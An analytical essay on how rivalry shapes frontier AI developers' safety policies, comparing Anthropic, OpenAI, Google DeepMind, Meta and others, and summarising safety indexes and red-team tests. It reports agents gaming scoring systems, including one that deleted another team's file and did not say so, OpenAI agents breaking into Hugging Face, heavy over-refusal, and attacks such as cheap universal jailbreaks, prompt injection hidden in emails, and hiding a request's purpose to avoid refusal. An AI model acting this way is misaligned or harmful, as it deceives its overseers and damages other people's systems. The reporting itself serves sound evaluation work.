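The least careful developer doesn't always determine whether a disaster happens, because many disasters require much more than a model. Anterola and colleagues treat a cyberattack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. With five steps at 50% each, an attack succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that made one step certain would only double that to 6%, while a model that raised every step to 80% would increase it to 33%. The danger from a weakly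 guarded model therefore depends on whether it helps with one part of an attack or with most of it.

Some steps can also be done in more than one way. An attacker can get into a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, for example, and needs only one to work. A model that adds a new way in can help the attacker even if it doesn't make the old ones easier.

Tse and colleagues point out that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so at the frontier the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Smaller models and ready-made modified versions reduce these requirements over time. But once one capable model without safeguards is freely available, a second of the same ability adds little for an attacker, so the risk of misuse, unlike the risk of accidents, doesn't keep growing with each careless developer.

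Defences outside the AI industry also affect the risk. Tse and colleagues conclude that whether a model is acceptable to release could depend on how well prepared society is. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check their orders for dangerous sequences, and somebody using the least guarded model would still have to get past that check. A biological attack also involves laboratory work that a model can't do. An attack on unpatched software has fewer such obstacles, so access to the least guarded model is more likely to determine whether it succeeds.

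## How have rivals' choices changed companies' own safety rules?

Companies publish and date each version of their safety frameworks, so outsiders can see when competitors' behaviour began to affect the rules. Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned reckless rivals only in an exception for emergencies. By April 2025, at least six companies had frameworks under which another developer's model could affect how much caution they required of themselves.

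### Anthropic's exceptions before 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and colleagues quote the policy's example, in which "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that a global catastrophe is imminent, and AI could help stop it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments.

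METR suggested a broader exception at the time. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea and later led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, quotes METR's suggested wording in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under that wording, a developer could continue if it thought the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

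In October 2024, Anthropic adopted a broad exception of its own. It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

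The 2023 exception was for using AI to stop a dangerous actor. The 2024 exception was for dropping precautions that no longer did much good, and it no longer required a rival to be malicious, since dangerous carelessness was enough.

Anthropic also loosened some rules but gave reasons unrelated to rivals. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying the shorter interval made teams rush. In May 2025, about a week before it first activated its level-3 security, it stopped requiring that level to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. These changes may help a company compete, but that doesn't prove competition caused them.

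### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with one list of precautions the company plans to take whatever its rivals do and another list it thinks the whole industry should follow. Several of the stricter precautions are now only on the industry list, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

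| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever safeguards fell short, unless the competitor clause applied | Promised in two situations |
| Existing level-3 safeguards | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Protecting weights from state-backed hackers | Required at higher levels of ability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Models able to do a junior Anthropic researcher's job | Anthropic had to show how it had reduced the risks | Threshold removed |
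| Overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future safety goals | Broad standards for higher levels | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| A rival's better safeguard | No commitment | A significant effort to match it if the cost is similar |

Anthropic has dropped its general pledge to pause but still has two narrower ones, both for what it calls highly capable models. In February 2026, the term meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Semafor reported the change as Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause.

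- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither pledge applies if even one close competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to hurry is likely to be strongest. The second pledge also becomes harder to trigger as the number of developers grows, because Anthropic would need strong evidence about each of them.

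The pledges also leave out models that are dangerous in other ways. If a model could help experts develop a new biological weapon but couldn't speed up research that much, Anthropic promises to extend its level-3 protections to more uses, but not to delay the model until those protections can keep the risk low.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two of the GovAI researchers behind the work on marginal risk, write that Anthropic has changed its starting point. It used to start from strict safeguards and might lower them if competitors were less careful. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, so the weakening concerns future models.

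Version 3.0 adds some checks on the use of marginal risk. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, and it justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors, its report must describe those competitors' abilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the board, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

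Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, though it was always free to do so. The trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report. But Anthropic now has to show the unredacted report to only 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

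### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic executive, told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

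In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. American politics had turned against regulation, some of the stricter requirements might be impossible for one company to meet alone, and tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But it couldn't show that the risk was high, and a laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available by the time it ended.

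Karnofsky writes that under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause if it declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. A pause would have greatly harmed the company and, he thought, done little for the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards would be ready in time. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but his account suggests that competition can bias the judgements that trigger a standard, and so weaken it before anyone rewrites it.

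Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing a junior researcher's job. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so it didn't use the uncertainty to avoid scrutiny. But version 3.0 removed the threshold just as it was becoming difficult to say that a model was below it.

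Karnofsky presents the rewrite mostly as a correction of design flaws, and doesn't think competition was the main reason for it. He had been pushing for it for about a year. The old rules led Anthropic to build better defences against people who tried to bypass its safeguards, but he thinks the next level's targets were too far out of reach to motivate anyone. He also doubts that a unilateral pause would persuade others to slow down, because some companies close behind the leaders would see it as an opportunity.

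Critics think Anthropic gave up something valuable when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the rewrite abandoned many earlier commitments, which he takes as a reason to ask how far anyone can trust the new ones. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible warning because it would have hurt the company so much. They don't expect people to react the same way to a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits an unacceptable risk and then justifies releasing the model. Karnofsky answers that most people would probably see a pause as crying wolf while the evidence remains ambiguous.

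Critics also object that Anthropic let people believe its old promise was binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression, although the policy always allowed revisions. He argues that companies should be able to correct bad rules without being presumed dishonourable. That is reasonable for a technical detail, but a pause commitment is meant to hold even when stopping would set the company back. If a company can revise it at that point, rivals have little reason to rely on it when they decide how careful to be.

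Williams and Freund suggest promises that would still make sense if rivals were careless, such as a minimum number of staff for safety work. They also think Anthropic should lobby harder for regulation if it believes only collective action can solve the problem. Overall, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they had already doubted that it would pause. They worry more that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

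Anthropic gives rivals' behaviour as its reason in the standard itself, which is unusually direct evidence that competition can change a written safety standard. Its explanation isn't neutral, though, because a company that wants to keep selling its models has an interest in blaming its competitors. There is much less evidence that competition has weakened the safeguards on any particular Anthropic model.

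### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, made no exception for what competitors did. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it changed this rule to allow the release of high-risk models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. That part of the change did not depend on what its rivals did.

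The same version added a clause for cases in which another developer releases a model with high or critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area on four conditions:

- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
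- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
- It shares information to support that claim.

The third condition stops two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it gives much less protection against an outsider with very weak safeguards. If OpenAI's filters blocked 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 20%, OpenAI could cut its own figure to 25% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the first condition would then prevent a large reduction, and that condition depends on OpenAI's own assessment.

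In 2026 OpenAI was under pressure to tighten its safety rules because its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and early tests suggested that a new model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as reasons for stronger monitoring, alignment and containment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework and that the new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%.

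In September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold and required stronger safeguards for it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* then proposed requiring developers to document their safety case before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice. An incident and a more dangerous model can therefore push a company towards stricter rules even while its competitors remain close.

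### Google DeepMind's wording and Meta's test

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, did not mention competitors' precautions either. In February 2025 the company wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Read literally, this could make the whole framework depend on what other developers do.

It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower version of the idea. It can now adjust the recommended security for a model's weights if the model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. This is a stronger commitment than February's, because a rival's carelessness is no longer a general reason to ignore the protocols.

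Meta's definition of a dangerous model depends partly on what other companies' models can do. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not happen without that particular model. If Meta and a competitor each had a model that could guide the same attack, removing one model would still leave the other available. On a strict reading, neither model would be critical, even though the attack could not happen without at least one of them.

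Williams and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some courts would still hold all the owners liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they caused together. Meta doesn't explain in detail how it applies its test, so it may not interpret the test this strictly.

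Microsoft and Amazon also published frameworks in February 2025 that compare a model with what is already available. Microsoft considers how much ability a model adds beyond existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research or existing tools, which might include other models. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier, so this baseline can rise quickly even if the frameworks don't change.

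Most of these provisions appeared within six months of Anthropic's October 2024 clause. The companies may have copied the idea from one another, but the timing is only weak evidence that they did. Many of them had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework before the French summit in February 2025, so several documents would have come out at about the same time anyway.

### What a company must establish before lowering its safeguards

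Comparing a new risk with existing ones is often sensible. If a dangerous recipe is already in every library, a model that repeats it adds little danger. Other industries also compare risks, but usually against a stricter baseline. One principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it reduce its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

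To justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a competitor, a company has to establish three things:

1. The competitor's model has crossed the capability threshold.
2. The competitor's safeguards are weaker than its own.
3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Companies find even the first of these hard to establish for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its level-3 safeguards as a precaution because it couldn't tell whether the model needed them. Anthropic would know much less about a rival's model, and might have to rely on a model card that exaggerates its abilities.

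A rival's safeguards can be just as hard to assess. The rival may keep some secret for security reasons, and outsiders can't easily see what it removed from its training data. If a company had an 80% chance of being right about each of the three points, and its errors were independent, it would be right about all three only 51% of the time. Competitive pressure could also bias all three judgements in the same direction.

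Even if the company is right about the competitor, the total risk from deliberate misuse stays the same if the company lowers its safeguards too only when attackers already know about the weakly guarded model and can easily switch to it. For example, say 30 of 100 would-be attackers know about that model and use it, while the rest use better-guarded ones. If the weakly guarded model helps half of the people who try to misuse it and the others help 5%, then 18 or 19 attackers get help. If every company lowered its safeguards to the same level, 50 would get help.

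The models must also be no more useful together than either is alone. Suppose an attack has two difficult steps. One model gives an attacker an 80% chance of completing the first step and a 10% chance of completing the second, and another model has the reverse odds. Either model alone gives an 8% chance of success, but an attacker who can use both has a 64% chance. Removing the safeguards from the second model therefore makes a large difference even though the first is already available.

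The argument fails for accidents, because they increase with the number of people who use a poorly guarded model. It also fails for loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction, because each risky model adds its own chance of this happening. Escaped models might also exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse.

The argument is strongest when attackers can easily run a well-known open-weight model for the same misuse. Expensive filters on requests that model already answers might annoy legitimate users and prevent very little harm. But this justifies lowering only the safeguards against that misuse, not those against accidents or loss of control.

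### How small increases add up

Even with accurate assessments, several small increases in risk can produce a large one. Suppose six companies together create a 2% chance of a disaster each year, and each company's rules let it weaken a safeguard if this raises the total risk by no more than a tenth. If each uses the full allowance, the first raises the risk from 2% to 2.2% and the second raises it from 2.2% to 2.42%. After *k* such decisions the risk is 2% × 1.1^*k*.

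| Stage | Total yearly risk | Increase from the latest decision |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0% | – |
| Each company has weakened one safeguard | 3.5% | 0.3 points |
| Each has weakened two | 6.3% | 0.6 points |
| Each has weakened three | 11.1% | 1.0 point |

The risk is now more than five times as high, although every company has followed its rule, because the baseline keeps rising. If all six had to compare the total with the original 2%, it could never exceed 2.2%, but they would have to agree on how to divide the permitted 0.2 points. Anthropic's Risk Reports could make this kind of drift easier to notice, because the company has promised to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

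One careless developer can also cause standards to fall suddenly. Suppose 100 million people use AI models, and five million of them use one from a developer whose weak safeguards lead to ten serious accidents a year per million users. The other developers' models cause one per million, so there are 145 accidents a year in total. If the other developers all cite the careless one to justify weakening their safeguards to the same level, the total rises to 1,000.

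The careless developer causes only 50 of those accidents itself. It has such a large effect because the other companies' rules treat its model as the baseline, even though few people use it.

### Have companies used these clauses?

There is no well-known case of a company openly invoking a competitor clause to lower its safeguards. In February 2026, and again in July, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. OpenAI's rule requires it to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, so outsiders would probably notice one if the company followed that rule. Companies may also hesitate for legal reasons, because a company that recognises a risk, introduces a safeguard and then weakens it would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

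Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether Meta, Microsoft or Amazon had relied on a comparison with competitors. These companies use such comparisons partly to decide whether a model counts as dangerous, so a rival's model could affect the result of an internal assessment without any announcement. Vague standards create a similar problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse must provide. A company with such a standard might be able to do less without needing an exception.

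A company can also change the rule itself, as Anthropic did. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to invoke its escape clause, but decided against it. He expected invoking the clause would alarm nobody and teach other developers that they could scrap commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

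## How much do safety practices differ from one developer to another?

Several large developers have never published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of developers' safety practices. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, assessed nine companies using evidence available up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe.

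### The AI Safety Index

The index has 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment:** the tests a company has run on its flagship models.
- **Current harms:** results on safety benchmarks, safeguards, past incidents and military work.
- **Safety frameworks:** how well the company's published policy identifies, measures and reduces risks.
- **Existential safety:** preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, and research on controlling it.
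- **Governance:** the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing:** openness about models, incidents and policy positions.

Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company in the domains they knew best. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 2.0 for a C, and averaged them within each domain. It then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

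| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
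| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

OpenAI's score is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, although one passage of the index gives it that grade.

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Zhipu had no published framework. The index doesn't count Zhipu and Concordia AI's 2026 framework for open-weight models. xAI had a framework, but the reviewers found no procedure in it linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. A company with such a framework could release a model it had found to be dangerous without breaking its own rules.

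The leaders also had large gaps in their safety practices. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the institute assessed. These trials compare what people can do with and without a model's help, which gives more direct evidence of danger than a quiz. Almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Developers therefore range from those that take some precautions to those that show little sign of taking any.

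### Who improved and who fell

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published seven months earlier, covered the same companies except Mistral.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the survey in 2025 | Answered the survey in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
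| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| Zhipu | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | No | No |

The average score of the top three hardly changed (2.35 to 2.32), while the average of the other five fell from 1.08 to 0.84. Only Meta improved. The gap in scores between the leaders and the followers therefore grew while the followers stayed only a few months behind in ability.

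Some of this change may come from the method. The institute surveys companies about practices they haven't made public, and answering is one of the indicators. Meta answered for the first time in 2026 and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers also had more substantial reasons for their scores. Meta had run more evaluations and explained its risk analysis in more detail, whereas xAI's evaluations had "gaping holes", including no data on whether its models could do AI research. The 2026 edition also has two new indicators, on incidents and military use, and a slightly different panel, so changes of a few hundredths of a point, like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, are too small to interpret.

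The Chinese companies' overall scores combine declines in some areas with gains in others. All three fell from a D or D+ for risk assessment in 2025 to an F in 2026. But on current harms, Zhipu rose from D to C- and Alibaba Cloud from D+ to C-, with benchmark results that one reviewer thought were better than expected. Their models seem to have become somewhat better behaved, while the companies showed reviewers less evidence of testing for severe risks.

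A developer can also weaken a safety rule without its score falling. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the edition after it retreated from its general pause commitment. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel as a whole seems to have given more weight to the new framework's detail and its provisions for outside review.

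### What the index can and cannot measure

The institute's own position on AI affects what it counts. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company that sincerely opposes such a ban loses credit, however carefully it tests its models. Outside experts do the grading, but some of them are campaigners too.

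The experts also decide for themselves how much each indicator matters within a domain, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers can't tell whether a C means that every expert gave a C or that half gave a B and half a D. The main division in the table, between the top three companies and the rest, doesn't depend on how the institute weights the domains, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher grade than any of the rest in every domain. The order of the remaining companies is much less certain, and the difference of 0.01 between Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud is negligible.

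A more serious problem is that the index mostly measures what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't assess how well companies protect their weights because they rarely disclose this. A developer that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing could get the same grade as one that doesn't test at all. The three companies with an F and Alibaba Cloud didn't answer the survey. Secrecy is itself a safety problem because outsiders can't check undisclosed precautions, but a secretive company isn't necessarily careless.

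### Tests of the models themselves

Researchers can avoid the disclosure problem by attacking the models directly. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. It built a toolkit that recombines known tricks for getting past safeguards, then used it to run several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among other dangers. From this, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

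Finding an attack that worked in every domain cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and finding one that worked only for cyber attacks cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost over $14,000. These figures measure how hard the search is for a fairly unskilled attacker, and experts could do better.

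On this measure Google looks much more like xAI than like Anthropic, although Google DeepMind ranks third in the AI Safety Index and xAI seventh. A company's documents are therefore a poor guide to how well its safeguards resist an attack. FAR.AI also says that every weakness it found has a known defence already in use at another developer, so the weaker companies could have done better without a scientific breakthrough.

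Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers many more models. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, measures how often a single attempt to get help with a chemical or biological weapon succeeds. The tracker has the following results for three models from November 2026, together with how often each model cheated when working as an agent:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating |
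|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These differences matter less against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, someone seeking help with a chemical weapon would have a 50% chance of succeeding after about 50 attempts on Astra and about 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. A developer that monitors accounts has more time to notice someone who needs 50 attempts than someone who needs 12, but it can't monitor people who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

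The cheating test is closer to a test of alignment, because nobody asks the model to misbehave. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents work through 25 scenarios in which a shortcut would satisfy the scoring system without doing the job properly. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

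Differences within one company can be just as large. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. A single grade for Google would hide most of this variation. A comparison between two developers can also depend heavily on which models the testers choose.

Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst in Gray Swan's tests of agents. In Gray Swan's November red-teaming competition, the easiest model to break was also open-weight and came from an American company, NVIDIA. Attacks on the model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, succeeded in 11.4% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break.

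### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, has published the most detailed tests of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had hidden in material such as an email. In simulation, agents that followed these instructions sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

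CAISI had an obvious conflict of interest in these tests. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" that showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The choice of models also favoured the American side, because all four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the top of the AI Safety Index. If CAISI had included Grok, the American average might have been considerably worse.

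CAISI's later work is harder to dismiss as propaganda because its results are mixed. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers gave Zhipu's model 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. It refused most of them, even when they used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it either. When CAISI used an automated system to tailor attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

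GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack. It seems to detect stated bad intentions much better than dangerous work, so an attacker could avoid a refusal by leaving out the reason for the request. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the published weights, but used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models over the internet with their usual filters switched on. Zhipu may have filters on its hosted service, but CAISI did not test that service. The results therefore show realistically what an attacker can get, but they aren't a fair measure of how careful Zhipu is with its own customers. An attacker who downloads the weights can also train away the remaining refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound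 on how easily people could misuse the model.

Testers without the same conflict of interest have reached similar conclusions. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its cyber-attack or risky biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber test. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI found that Moonshot's safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting any of the cyber-attacks they tested. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network.

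More refusals aren't always better, because defenders also need to study attacks. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A model that refused all requests about attacks would score well on SaferAI's test but be useless for this defensive work.

Chinese models don't always score lower than American ones, either. In August, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), published by a company that sells security products, gave a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family 93.2 points for security. Two of OpenAI's smaller models got 92.4 and 91.7, and Claude Fable 5 got 98.0. Chinese researchers also run comparisons. For *A Safety Report*, Ma, Wang and colleagues, led by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI alongside Chinese ones from Alibaba and ByteDance.

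### What Chinese rules require

American and European standards rely heavily on documents that companies write about themselves. In China, binding rules require developers to label AI-generated content and report incidents, and voluntary national standards describe how to manage risk. The Future of Life Institute judged in 2025 that these rules made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some indicators. The institute gives its reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation to make their grading fairer.

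The rules have different targets from the frameworks, though. Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters that the rules deal more with political content and social stability than with catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. A label on an AI-generated video helps viewers recognise it but doesn't stop a model from writing an attack on a hospital's computers. A Chinese developer could obey every binding rule and still release a model like GLM-5.2, which would help with such an attack if the user didn't mention the purpose.

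The AI Safety Index's reviewers criticised companies that leave extreme risks to the authorities, calling this "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. The criticism is fair if the authorities have no plan for those risks either. But a company that expects its government to set the rules has less reason to write a safety framework than one trying to show it can regulate itself, so the missing frameworks partly reflect a different division of responsibility between companies and government.

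The two systems have also moved closer together. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026) calls this a striking turn for a government that had promised light regulation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both countries, the people who know most about testing models often have no power to act on the results.

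Chinese institutions have published a good deal about extreme risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, has run a safety benchmark with an industry alliance since April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that the 2026 round includes a test of how autonomously AI can write code. CAICT also published a 58-page report on AI safety in November 2025. A report from the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to China's main internet regulator, put more emphasis than before on monitoring frontier risks worldwide and preparing for emergencies. But the newsletter AI Safety in China noted that official summaries of the conference's main sessions didn't address AI safety, which suggests that experts were more interested than political leaders.

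The companies themselves have published less. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks and that Zhipu said it was working on a plan for existential risk. Zhipu also let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. By June 2026, neither company had published a framework that the index recognised.

### Why the differences are so large

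Nationality explains less of the difference in safety practices than political arguments about Chinese AI suggest. The five American companies in the 2026 index average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of 1.04, but Anthropic and xAI, both American, are 2.01 points apart. Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI laws. Its score shows that strict laws don't guarantee careful companies, but it is the only European company in the index, so the result is little evidence of European law's overall effect.

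Money and chips help developers build strong safeguards, and FAR.AI attributes the strongest ones it tested to more than a year of steady investment. But xAI got a failing grade and Meta got a D+, even though both are among the five developers with the most computing power. Google has enormous resources and still released a model that FAR.AI could break for under $300. A small developer might not be able to afford layered filters and months of testing, but lack of money can't explain weak safeguards at the largest companies.

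The three leaders in safety are also the three companies most consistently at the frontier. They encounter dangerous abilities first, so they have had more reason and more time to prepare. A follower could reasonably take fewer precautions if its models were too weak to do much harm. That justification was already weaker by mid-2026, when GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the frontier in hacking. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was further behind, trailing the best American models by about eight months overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

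All four companies without a framework publish open-weight models. They may see little point in a framework built around filters and account monitoring, which they can't enforce on downloaded copies. But OpenAI and NVIDIA also publish open-weight models and have frameworks, so open release doesn't prevent a company from having one.

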